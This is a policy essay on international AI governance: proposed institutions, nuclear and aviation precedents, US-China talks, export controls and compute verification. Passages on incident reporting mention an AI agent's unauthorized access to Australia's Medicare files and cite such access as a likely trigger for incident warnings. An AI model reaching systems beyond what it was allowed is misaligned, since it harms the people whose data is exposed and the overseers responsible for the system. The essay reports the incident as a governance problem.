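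Suppose a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, with a quarter of the loss falling on a country that is deciding whether to loosen its AI rules. If looser rules raise the probability of the catastrophe by one in 1,000, the expected loss is $10 billion for the world but only $2.5 billion for that country. A gain of $5 billion from looser rules is enough to persuade its government, although the world has a net expected loss of $5 billion. If a rival then does the same, neither country gets the lead it wanted and both face more risk.

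American officials talk about AI in similar terms. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters on November 20, using "SI" for "super intelligence," his term for AI (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that the United States must stay ahead of China. Ho and colleagues expected this pressure to grow as AI improved.

Market access rules slightly weaken the incentive to relax regulation. If American companies have to meet European standards anyway, Washington gains less by relaxing its own. But the AI Act doesn't cover military uses, where the fear of falling behind is probably strongest. A powerful government can also put pressure on foreign governments that regulate its companies. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs on countries with digital rules that he said discriminated against American technology.

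### Four institutions on paper

Access rules leave gaps, so Ho and colleagues looked at what governments could do together. They listed eight functions and grouped them into four possible institutions, which could be new or grow out of existing ones. They didn't claim that this grouping was the best one. Four of the paper's 11 authors worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and a fifth, Gillian Hadfield, was a contractor for OpenAI.

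A **Commission on Frontier AI** would bring experts together to assess what advanced AI can do, what risks it poses and how to reduce them. The usual precedent is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), whose scientists review published research for governments without telling them what to do. A recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Frontier AI has no comparable body of research, so the Commission's scientists would have less protection from political pressure. Broad membership would make its findings more legitimate but agreement harder. Ho and colleagues thought a Commission worthwhile in most circumstances but warned that less formal panels might be needed to keep up with the technology.

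An **Advanced AI Governance Organization** would set international safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check whether they do. The International Civil Aviation Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, already monitor whether countries have adequate regulations. Checks on AI could range from self-reporting by governments, as under the Paris climate agreement, to inspections of data centers.

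The main weakness of the proposed international bodies is that countries can refuse to join, and those with frontier companies have the most to lose by joining. Ho and colleagues suggest offering access to AI technology or computing power as an incentive. Setting international standards is also slow. If members took three years to agree on a test, the models it was written for would be out of date. A small group of countries could move faster, but others might later resent rules they had no part in writing.

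A **Frontier AI Collaborative** would develop or buy advanced AI and give underserved countries access to it. It could be modeled on Gavi, a partnership that funds vaccines for poorer countries and negotiates bulk purchases. Current AI models are trained for only a small fraction of the world's more than 7,000 languages, and The Standard reports that translation errors can affect diagnoses and treatment.

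The Collaborative could also offer its technology to countries that agree to stricter rules, or use it to find and repair flaws in critical infrastructure. But attackers could use the same technology, so sharing it widely would add to the proliferation that the other institutions are trying to prevent. Access may also do little for a country that lacks reliable electricity, trained staff or local companies that can use the technology.

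An **AI Safety Project** would bring leading researchers together to make AI systems more reliable and harder to misuse. It would resemble CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and would give researchers a large supply of computing power and access to companies' models. Companies might refuse that access, because a visiting researcher could copy a model's weights or learn how to reproduce it. Some work, such as designing tests, needs only access through a programming interface. Research into a model's internal workings needs the weights, but an older, less sensitive model may be enough.

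The Project could also make companies less safe by hiring away the people who check their models. Ho and colleagues suggest letting researchers work for both, which would succeed only if the companies were willing to share their staff.

### The nuclear inspection model

The strictest version of the Governance Organization would send inspectors into data centers. In *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman and his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Projects above a certain level of capability or computing power would be subject to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. UN Secretary-General António Guterres supported the idea the following month.

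Much of the IAEA's inspection work is accounting. Countries declare their nuclear material, and inspectors measure it, seal it, film it and compare the results with the records. Inspectors aim to detect whether anyone has diverted enough material for a bomb, which the agency puts at about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

An AI agency could count chips instead. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a training run of 10²⁶ operations that lasts 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) needs

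10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 32,000 chips

With cooling, they would use roughly 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes, so the site would be hard to hide.

The main criticism of the analogy is that AI has nothing equivalent to uranium. Ian Stewart, a nonproliferation researcher, was an early skeptic in *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023). Physics determines how much uranium a bomb needs, whereas the number of chips needed for a given AI capability falls as algorithms improve. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, a capability that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 1,200 in three years. Those chips would need less than two megawatts and could sit unnoticed in an ordinary data center. Better chips would reduce the number further. Unlike uranium, a model's weights can also be copied.

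The political differences may be even harder to overcome. The IAEA's full inspections apply to countries that have given up nuclear weapons, while the five recognized nuclear powers accept inspections only at sites they choose to offer. An AI agency would have to start with the United States and China, the countries with the most advanced models and the most secrets to protect. The IAEA also developed slowly. It opened in 1957, 12 years after Hiroshima, and began full inspections only after the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. Iraq still hid a weapons program from inspectors until after the 1991 Gulf War.

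Inspections would be easier because advanced chips come from very few factories and the two countries together have 90 percent of the computing power in the top 500 systems. An agreement between their governments would therefore cover most of what an inspector would want to see. Ho and colleagues also suggest that automated monitoring could check large training runs without revealing secrets, although they expect monitoring between major rivals to be very difficult. Inspections look technically possible for the largest training runs, but neither government has yet shown any sign of accepting them.

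### What exists now

Of the four institutions, only the Commission has a close real-world equivalent, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members to three-year terms, and they first met in March 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of the Ho paper, chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa. The panel released a preliminary report on July 1, and a fuller one is due in 2027. The preliminary report covers seven fields, from AI science to child safety, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

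The panel says that policymakers need evidence, but by the time it is clear, it may be too late to act, a dilemma the 2023 papers also recognized. The panel found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models. It also counted more than 40 AI governance frameworks and ethical guidelines, but found that people rarely test whether they work, according to WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026).

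Politicization is as much a concern for this panel as it was for the proposed Commission. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that scientists need freedom from political influence, while governments need assessments that account for political realities. He warns that bodies that fail to maintain this balance lose their authority.

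Bengio also chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. More than 100 experts contributed to its second edition, published in February 2026. The report overlaps with the UN panel's broader survey but concentrates on the risks of general-purpose AI, so it is more useful to a frontier regulator. Neither the UN panel nor the group behind the report can require a company to provide evidence.

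The panel's findings feed into the UN's annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7. Governments, technology companies, academics and civil society groups discussed how to regulate AI, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026). The Dialogue gives countries without frontier companies a chance to be heard, but it can't impose rules.

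Government testing bodies have their own network, which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore, Kenya and the EU, but not China. They have tested models together and compared their methods, which is a small part of what an AI Safety Project would do. The network has no laboratory of its own, and its members can share only the access that companies or national laws give them.

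The Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large advanced economies, published a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. Since 2025, the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has run a reporting framework based on the code. Companies answer standard questions about how they identify and manage risks. The OECD publishes the answers, which makes companies easier to compare, but nobody independently checks them. About 20 organizations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

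### The American and Chinese talks

None of these bodies brings American and Chinese officials together to handle an AI emergency. The two governments held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second round followed under Biden. They tried again in September 2026, this time as part of their trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

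Later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and said the two countries would meet by November. The announcement did not specify when the incident channel would start, which incidents it would cover or what information the countries would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

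Trump and Xi discussed AI again on November 19 in Shenzhen, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Afterward, he instead announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

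If China understands the commitment the same way, it goes beyond Biden and Xi's November 2024 statement that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the details come from Bessent. The Chinese account said more generally that the countries should coordinate to prevent safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi says US should do ‘right thing’ on Taiwan* (2026). Neither account mentions a way for either country to check whether the other complies.

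A wider agreement looks unlikely soon. *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, in Yeni Şafak, reports that China wants the UN to have a central role in governing AI. At the Shenzhen summit, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together, Frudd reported. Trump's two statements are compatible if he means that each country should write its own rules after talking to the other. He and Xi are due to meet again in December at the Group of 20 summit in Miami, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

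### The functions nobody performs

The table compares existing arrangements with the eight functions in the Ho paper. The last row adds the exchange of warnings about incidents, which the paper doesn't list separately.

| Function | Who does some of it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Build consensus on risks | UN panel; *International AI Safety Report*; Global Dialogue | A right to evidence held by companies |
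| Conduct safety research | Network of government institutes | A shared laboratory with its own computing power |
| Set safety standards | G7 code; international standards bodies | Binding limits for frontier models |
| Help countries apply standards | Network of institutes, mainly for members | Technical help for most other countries |
| Monitor compliance | G7 framework, through companies' own answers | Independent checks on companies or governments |
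| Control inputs such as chips | National export controls | An international agreement |
| Develop frontier AI | Companies | An international public project |
| Distribute access to AI | Companies; some aid programs | Access in exchange for accepting safety rules |
| Warn other countries of incidents | US-China channel, agreed but not yet defined | Any general duty to warn the country affected |

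Most existing international work studies and discusses AI. No international body can inspect a frontier developer, check whether a government enforces its own rules or order anyone to stop a model. These are the functions that could reassure a government that its rivals were not cheating, but they also require the most trust between rivals, so they will probably come last.

Exchanging warnings should be easier than arranging inspections, because a government can report an incident without letting in foreign inspectors. The nuclear industry also provides a better precedent for warnings than for inspections. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, the Soviet Union said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish power plant noticed the radiation. That September, countries adopted a convention that requires a government to notify others promptly if a nuclear accident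 could affect them. It took effect in October.

Nothing comparable exists for AI, and a government can only pass on warnings it has received. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both countries would first need domestic systems that require major AI companies to report serious incidents. They would then have to agree on which incidents to tell each other about. He thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online systems in either country.

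A case like the Medicare one would meet that description if it happened in China, but the United States isn't ready to do its part in the system. SB 53 would probably not have required OpenAI to report the access to California, and no federal law in force sets a general duty to report such incidents to the federal government. Even with a direct line to Beijing, the White House could therefore learn about the intrusion from the Chinese government rather than from OpenAI.

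## How national rules could be tied to international ones

Most international cooperation on AI safety depends on domestic law, though some forms need much more of it than others. For example, the White House can't warn Beijing about an incident that no company had to report to it. Under the most ambitious proposal, an international body would judge how well each country regulates its own AI companies, and other countries would restrict trade with any country that fails.

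### Certifying countries instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, call this approach jurisdictional certification. They proposed an International AI Organization (IAIO), which would work as follows:

1. The IAIO sets minimum standards for national AI regulation, in consultation with regulators, companies and academics.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and supervises its own companies. In the paper's example, a country would license models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations, the companies that train them, and data centers with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
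3. The IAIO checks whether the country has adopted the rules and can reliably enforce them. If so, it certifies the country.
4. Certified countries ban imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries. They may also refuse to sell those countries chips and other inputs.
5. A country has to keep meeting the standards to stay certified.

The compute threshold in this example is one-hundredth of those in California's law and the FRONTIER Act, and no American law requires a license. The United States would therefore fail this version of the standards. Trager and colleagues offered this version only as one option, and expected the threshold to change as algorithms improved.

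Certifying countries instead of companies helps protect trade secrets. An international inspector who examined a leading laboratory might learn how it trains its models, and a rival government might learn it from the inspector. When countries are certified, the laboratory's own government inspects it. The IAIO would still need some sensitive knowledge, because nobody can set a sensible compute threshold without knowing how efficient the best algorithms are. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the IAEA, the nuclear inspection agency, which limits the intelligence it receives from governments to a few staff members bound by nondisclosure agreements. They expect governments to withhold some information anyway.

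Countries without enough experts could ask the IAIO to monitor their companies for them, but would still have to impose any penalties themselves.

### A case with three countries

Suppose three countries, Arden, Brava and Corin, trade with one another. Arden has a frontier developer and a capable regulator, so the IAIO certifies it. Brava has one small AI company and few experts, but it passes the necessary laws and lets the IAIO do the monitoring, so the IAIO certifies it too. Corin has a frontier developer and has copied Arden's statute, but the IAIO turns it down because its regulator has no inspectors and has never refused a license.

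Corin's developer earns $4 billion a year, including $2 billion in Arden and $1 billion in Brava, and keeps 30 percent as profit. When both countries close their markets, it loses $900 million a year in profit. If a working regulatory system would cost Corin's government $50 million a year and the developer $200 million, Corin gains $650 million a year by building one. Other industries would also want the system, because without it a Corin carmaker that designs engines with the local model would have to switch to a certified model or lose its customers in Arden.

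If the developer instead earns $3.6 billion of its $4 billion at home, staying out costs it only $120 million a year, less than the $250 million that certification would cost. Trade restrictions therefore put the least pressure on countries with large home markets, including the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced models.

Brava might be tempted to keep buying Corin's model if it is cheap. In the stronger version of the proposal, a country must put the trade restrictions into its own law to be certified, so Brava would risk losing its own certificate if it kept buying. International agreements usually fail when too few countries punish a violator. Trager and colleagues point out that under this proposal, countries would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules. But they also warn that if an important market such as Arden left, others might follow and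 the agreement could unravel.

Nobody can tell from a car which model helped to design it, so customs officers would have to rely on companies' records to enforce a ban. Even a well-enforced ban, like other market access rules, would do little about downloaded open-weight models or attacks from abroad.

A dispute over shrimp imports suggests that trade law is a manageable obstacle. Since 1989, a US law has restricted shrimp imports from countries that the State Department has not certified as protecting sea turtles. In 1998 the World Trade Organization's appeals judges accepted the law's purpose but ruled that the United States was applying it unfairly. In 2001 they accepted revised rules that let countries use other methods if they worked about as well as the American ones. A ban on AI imports would probably need the same flexibility.

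The proposal also leaves out military AI, as many national laws do. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) left defense and national security out of its survey because governments often don't publish those rules, so researchers can't tell whether a rule is secret or doesn't exist. The IAIO would have the same difficulty, and a certified country could run a military project that met none of the organization's standards.

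### What aviation audits have achieved

Aviation is the closest precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits eight critical elements of each country's system for overseeing its airlines, according to ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions about USOAP*. In the audits from 2022 to 2024, countries had effectively implemented 68.67 percent of the requirements on average, and only 56.05 percent of those for investigating accidents, according to ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022–2024*. If the IAIO demanded full compliance, as Trager and colleagues suggest, it might be able to certify hardly any countries.

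ICAO cannot ground a country's airlines, so it relies on national governments to enforce its standards. The FAA, the American aviation regulator, makes its own assessments of other countries' regulators. Under its *IASA Results Definitions*, a country is in Category 1 if its regulator meets ICAO standards and in Category 2 if it doesn't. These ratings don't assess individual airlines, so a careful airline can suffer because its country's regulator falls short.

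In May 2021, for example, the FAA downgraded Mexico to Category 2. Mexican airlines could keep their existing US routes but not add new ones, and Aeromexico could not fly newly delivered planes to the United States. The head of Mexico's air transportation chamber put the losses at more than $1 billion over two years, according to Skift (2023). She represented the airlines, so her figure may be high. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained Category 1 in September 2023.

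The downgrade's effect is hard to separate from the pandemic's. Mexican airlines' share of the country's international traffic fell from 31.8 percent in 2019 to 24.6 percent in early 2022, and a study cited by Aviación al Día (2022) attributes the fall to both. But the share for 2021 was 22.3 percent. If that figure covers the same months, January to April, the share had already reached its low point before the downgrade and rose slightly afterward. The same problem arises for Malaysia, which the FAA downgraded on November 11, 2019 (Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin, 2021), a few months before the pandemic stopped most flights.

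The evidence that audits save lives is suggestive at best. The Flight Safety Foundation (2007) reports that ICAO found a very strong correlation between weak government oversight and regions' accident rates. But regions with weak regulators also tend to have older aircraft and worse airports. Trager and colleagues note that civil aviation accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Jet engines, radar and better training surely explain much of that improvement, and nobody knows how much the audits contributed.

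### What grey-listing has achieved

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an international body that fights money laundering, puts countries that have weak controls but are working to fix them on a public grey list. Listing imposes no formal restrictions. It works because banks and investors see listed countries as risky and do less business there.

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund, estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6 percent of GDP. This is a share of quarterly GDP, so a country that produces $400 billion a year would lose about $7.6 billion in a quarter. They used quarterly data on 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. Many other things affect investment, from American interest rates to a country's credit rating, so they used a machine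 learning method called lasso to choose which ones to control for.

That estimate is probably too high. Several earlier studies found little or no effect. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, put the fall at between 1.3 and 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP, or $1.3 billion to $2.6 billion for the same country. When they compared flows just before and just after FATF published each decision, they found a drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Even these lower figures are large enough for a finance minister to notice. They may be lower partly because Lagarda and Verastegui tried to separate the effect of the listing itself from investors' reactions to the long evaluation before it.

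Governments do respond to this pressure. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with FATF's recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012. But Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results do not show whether money laundering fell, and they cite a 2025 study arguing that listing can trap developing countries in superficial compliance. They also found that after a country left the list, inflows regained only 40 to 70 percent of what they had lost. Because these losses continue after delisting, governments have a reason to reform before they are listed, but also to resist being assessed at all.

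These precedents suggest that certification could change what governments do, but AI differs from both in important ways. Banks enforce FATF's list because their own regulators can fine them for handling illicit money, and they employ large compliance departments to avoid doing so. Buyers of AI have no similar reason to ask where a model came from. Cloud companies and chip sellers could enforce certification as banks enforce the list, but only if their governments made them liable.

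The grey list also works best on countries with little power. Lagarda and Verastegui found the effect mostly in emerging and developing economies. FATF has never listed the United States or China, although its evaluators rated American rules on disclosing company ownership noncompliant in 2016. An AI regime would most need to work on those two countries. Trager and colleagues recognize that the great powers share fewer interests in AI than in aviation or nuclear power. As a partial remedy, they suggest guaranteeing seats on the IAIO's board to the countries with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for nuclear technology.

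In a shorter account, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest that a few major players could start the regime and use their trade rules to draw in others. A small group could agree faster and share secrets more easily. If it left out China, however, it would mostly bind countries that already agreed with one another.

### Links that need less agreement

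Countries can connect their rules without a new organization. The loosest way is for a national law to refer to international standards. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, a large developer's safety framework would have to incorporate "widely-accepted national, international, and industry approaches," according to the summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. This clause could bring better practices from abroad into American rules without another act of Congress. But "widely-accepted" is vague, and approaches differ, so a developer could choose the easiest one to follow.

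The EU gives standards more legal weight. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a product is presumed to comply with the AI Act if it meets a harmonized standard, which is one that the EU has requested and listed in its *Official Journal*. India has adopted two international AI standards as its own, including ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organization should manage its AI systems. A certificate under that standard shows that a company has a process for handling risk, not that its models are safe. Standards can limit risk only if a domestic official can decide which ones count and reject a framework that falls short. The European Commission has that power, and the FRONTIER Act would give some of it to the new Under Secretary of Commerce.

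Mutual recognition goes further, because one country accepts another's audits or tests in place of its own. Countries already do this for many products through accreditation. A national body checks the laboratories and certifiers in its country, and its foreign counterparts check the national body, so that a certificate issued in Japan can be accepted in Brazil. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) argues that governments could build on these accreditation networks but would have to extend them to AI. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses membership in them as one measure of a country's capacity for cross-border cooperation.

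Relying on another country's regulator takes a lot of preparation. In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration agreed to rely on European inspections of drug factories once it had assessed each member state's inspectors, and it finished those assessments in July 2019. Trust between regulators can also break down. European regulators had long relied heavily on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to certify Boeing aircraft, but after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people, they reviewed the plane themselves and cleared it about two months after the FAA did.

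For frontier AI, each country would need the power to require audits, license auditors and revoke the licenses of bad ones. Without a domestic audit requirement, there would be no audits for other countries to recognize. Unequal licensing standards would be just as harmful, since a developer could hire an auditor from the most lenient country and use the report everywhere. The US has no federal audit requirement. Illinois has one, but it would be awkward for the EU to arrange mutual recognition with a single state.

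National institutes can test models together without agreeing to accept each other's conclusions. In December 2024, the American and British institutes published a joint evaluation of OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before its release. On the American set of 40 cybersecurity challenges, o1 solved 45 percent and the best comparison model solved 35 percent. On the British set, where the results are harder to compare, o1 solved 36 percent of the apprentice-level tasks and the best comparison model solved 46 percent. A government that saw only one set of results would have reached a wrong, or at least incomplete, conclusion about whether o1 was an advance. This is a good reason to test jointly and not to accept a single foreign test as final.

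Joint testing requires access to the model and permission to share the results. The American and British institutes need companies' consent for both, while the AI Act lets the European Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators that have agreed to protect it.

Sharing incident reports requires the same permission, plus a domestic duty to report. Suppose the United States had required companies to report incidents like the access to Australia's Medicare files within 72 hours, and had promised to warn affected countries within another 24. If OpenAI learned of the access on August 1, Australia would have known by August 5 instead of September 10. Other countries would also need to offer immunity like that in the AI Incident Reporting Act, because a company may hesitate to write a frank report if an overseas prosecutor can use it.

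### Chips as leverage

Export controls, which require companies to get their government's permission to sell certain goods abroad, let governments apply stronger pressure than market access does. Ho and colleagues note that the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips or the machines that make them. Few companies can make either, so a country that loses access can't easily find another supplier.

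In a 2025 paper on four institutions for governing frontier AI, Haydn Belfield proposed requiring countries to have an internationally certified system of frontier regulation before they could import advanced chips. Trager and colleagues made chip exports an optional part of their plan. A condition on chip imports would affect a country like the second version of Corin, which sells little abroad but trains its models on imported hardware.

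Under today's export controls, China can't regain access to top American chips by regulating its developers better, because Washington's main aim is to keep a technological and military lead. For the controls to become an incentive for safety, the United States would have to be willing to sell its best chips to a rival that met safety standards. Few members of Congress seem ready for that. According to Lau and colleagues, a revised version of the AI OVERWATCH Act would permanently bar China from buying or remotely using the top chips.

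Meanwhile, the administration has been selling access for other reasons. In December 2025 it agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. By May 11, 2026, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of almost 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, as assumed earlier, they could support about 27 simultaneous 90-day training runs of 10²⁶ operations each. None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Even so, by approving sales on this scale without asking for any safety commitment, the administration has given up much of its bargaining power.

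Chinese developers can also get around the controls. They could rent restricted chips in overseas data centers until the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on November 16 to address the loophole. A week later, the department blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company accused of helping restricted chips reach China. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report that Commerce agents had investigated the company for months before the case moved to the Justice Department in late 2025. In a 2025 report published by the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their central estimate was 140,000, while a run of 10²⁶ operations needs only about 32,000.

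### What checks on compute could show

Chip smuggling also matters for any treaty, because inspectors can only check chips they know about. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a registry that gives each advanced chip a unique identity and records its owner. Other checks could build on this registry.

| Check | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Registry and sales records | Who owns each declared chip | Smuggled or secretly resold chips |
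| Signal delay | The farthest a chip can be from a trusted server | Who is using the chip, and for what |
| Power use and site visits | Roughly how much computing a site can do | Whether it is training a model or serving customers |
| Chip logs | Whether a training run matches the developer's account of it | Whether the model is dangerous |

The signal check relies on the speed of light. Data travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 8 milliseconds, the signal took at most 4 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 800 kilometers. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, would need at least 38 milliseconds to respond. A smuggler can add delay but can't remove it, so a chip can be made to appear farther away than it is, but not closer. Nvidia has announced that it will require some overseas cloud providers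 to verify where their chips are, according to Lau and colleagues.

In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check what chips have been used for. Chips would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model they were training. The developer would give inspectors a record of the whole training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched.

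Inspectors would not have to examine every chip. Suppose a country has a million registered chips and secretly uses 32,000 of them, or 3.2 percent, for a banned run. If the logs are reliable, the number of randomly chosen chips, n, that gives inspectors a 95 percent chance of finding at least one of them comes from

(1 − 0.032)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives n ≈ 93. But if the country uses 32,000 smuggled chips that aren't in the registry, inspectors could check all million registered ones and find nothing. The failures of 2026 are therefore a problem for arms control as well as for export policy.

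*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent layers of verification, including security features in chips, separate monitoring devices and protection for whistleblowers. The researchers think governments could eventually check each other's large-scale AI work, but much of the technology still has to be built or tested against determined attempts to cheat. None of these layers would measure a model's safety. A country could pass every check on compute and still release a model that helps people make weapons, so the models would need testing as well.

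### Which has to come first

Trager and colleagues assume that countries with advanced AI have begun to regulate it. An international body can certify a national regulator only once that regulator exists. Belfield's plan also begins with domestic rules, which an international agency then harmonizes and monitors. Paul Triolo made a similar argument in 2026 about the US-China incident channel, saying that each country first needs its own reporting system.

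National rules also give negotiators a starting point. Legislators can learn how burdensome a reporting deadline or an audit is before they promise it to other countries, and a mistake in a statute is easier to correct than one in a treaty.

The main reason to doubt this order is that, as Ho and colleagues wrote, the benefits of rapid AI development make adequate regulation less likely without international cooperation. If so, a government that waits for strong national laws before negotiating may never negotiate. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty with a compute threshold above which developers would need outside audits, and a network of national institutes with the authority to pause development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which considers superintelligence likely to be fatal, went further in November 2025 with a draft agreement, led by the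 United States and China, that would ban training above 10²⁴ operations. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates, called for an international agreement on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. That deadline is now weeks away, and no such agreement appears close.

The earlier example of a country that loosens its rules shows when this objection holds. Suppose a country that loosens alone gains $5 billion at its rival's expense, that the gains cancel out if both loosen, and that each country's loosening costs both of them $2.5 billion in expected damage. The table gives the result for one country, in billions of dollars.

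| | Rival stays strict | Rival loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Stay strict | 0 | −7.5 |
| Loosen | +2.5 | −5 |

The country does better by loosening its rules whatever its rival does, but if both loosen, both end up $5 billion worse off than if they had stayed strict. Neither country can fix this alone, which is what Ho and colleagues feared.

Now suppose the rule protects model weights from theft, and that dropping it would save only $0.1 billion but add the same risk. Dropping it would then leave the country $2.4 billion worse off than keeping it, whatever the rival does. A government that understood this would keep the rule without a treaty.

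Whether national or international rules should come first therefore depends on how much competitive advantage a government would lose by acting alone. It loses little, compared with the risks it reduces, by requiring companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and secure model weights, and California, New York and the EU adopted such rules without waiting for China. It loses much more from long pauses and caps on training if a rival ignores them. Anthropic weakened its pledge to pause because of its competitors, which is a small example of what can happen when such a promise binds only one side.

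An agreement can also require countries to build the systems it depends on. The revised International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007, require governments to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of identifying a possible international health emergency and to develop the surveillance needed to detect one. Most countries missed the original 2012 deadline for developing that surveillance, so a treaty can prompt this domestic work but can't substitute for it.

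A legislature could commit to expensive rules on the condition that other countries do the same. For example, Congress could pass a cap on training that would take effect only once China had adopted an equivalent cap and accepted checks on it. The law would cost American companies nothing until then, and would give Chinese negotiators a definite offer. But the US government would have to confirm that China was complying, and it could not rely on a registry that missed 140,000 smuggled chips to do so.
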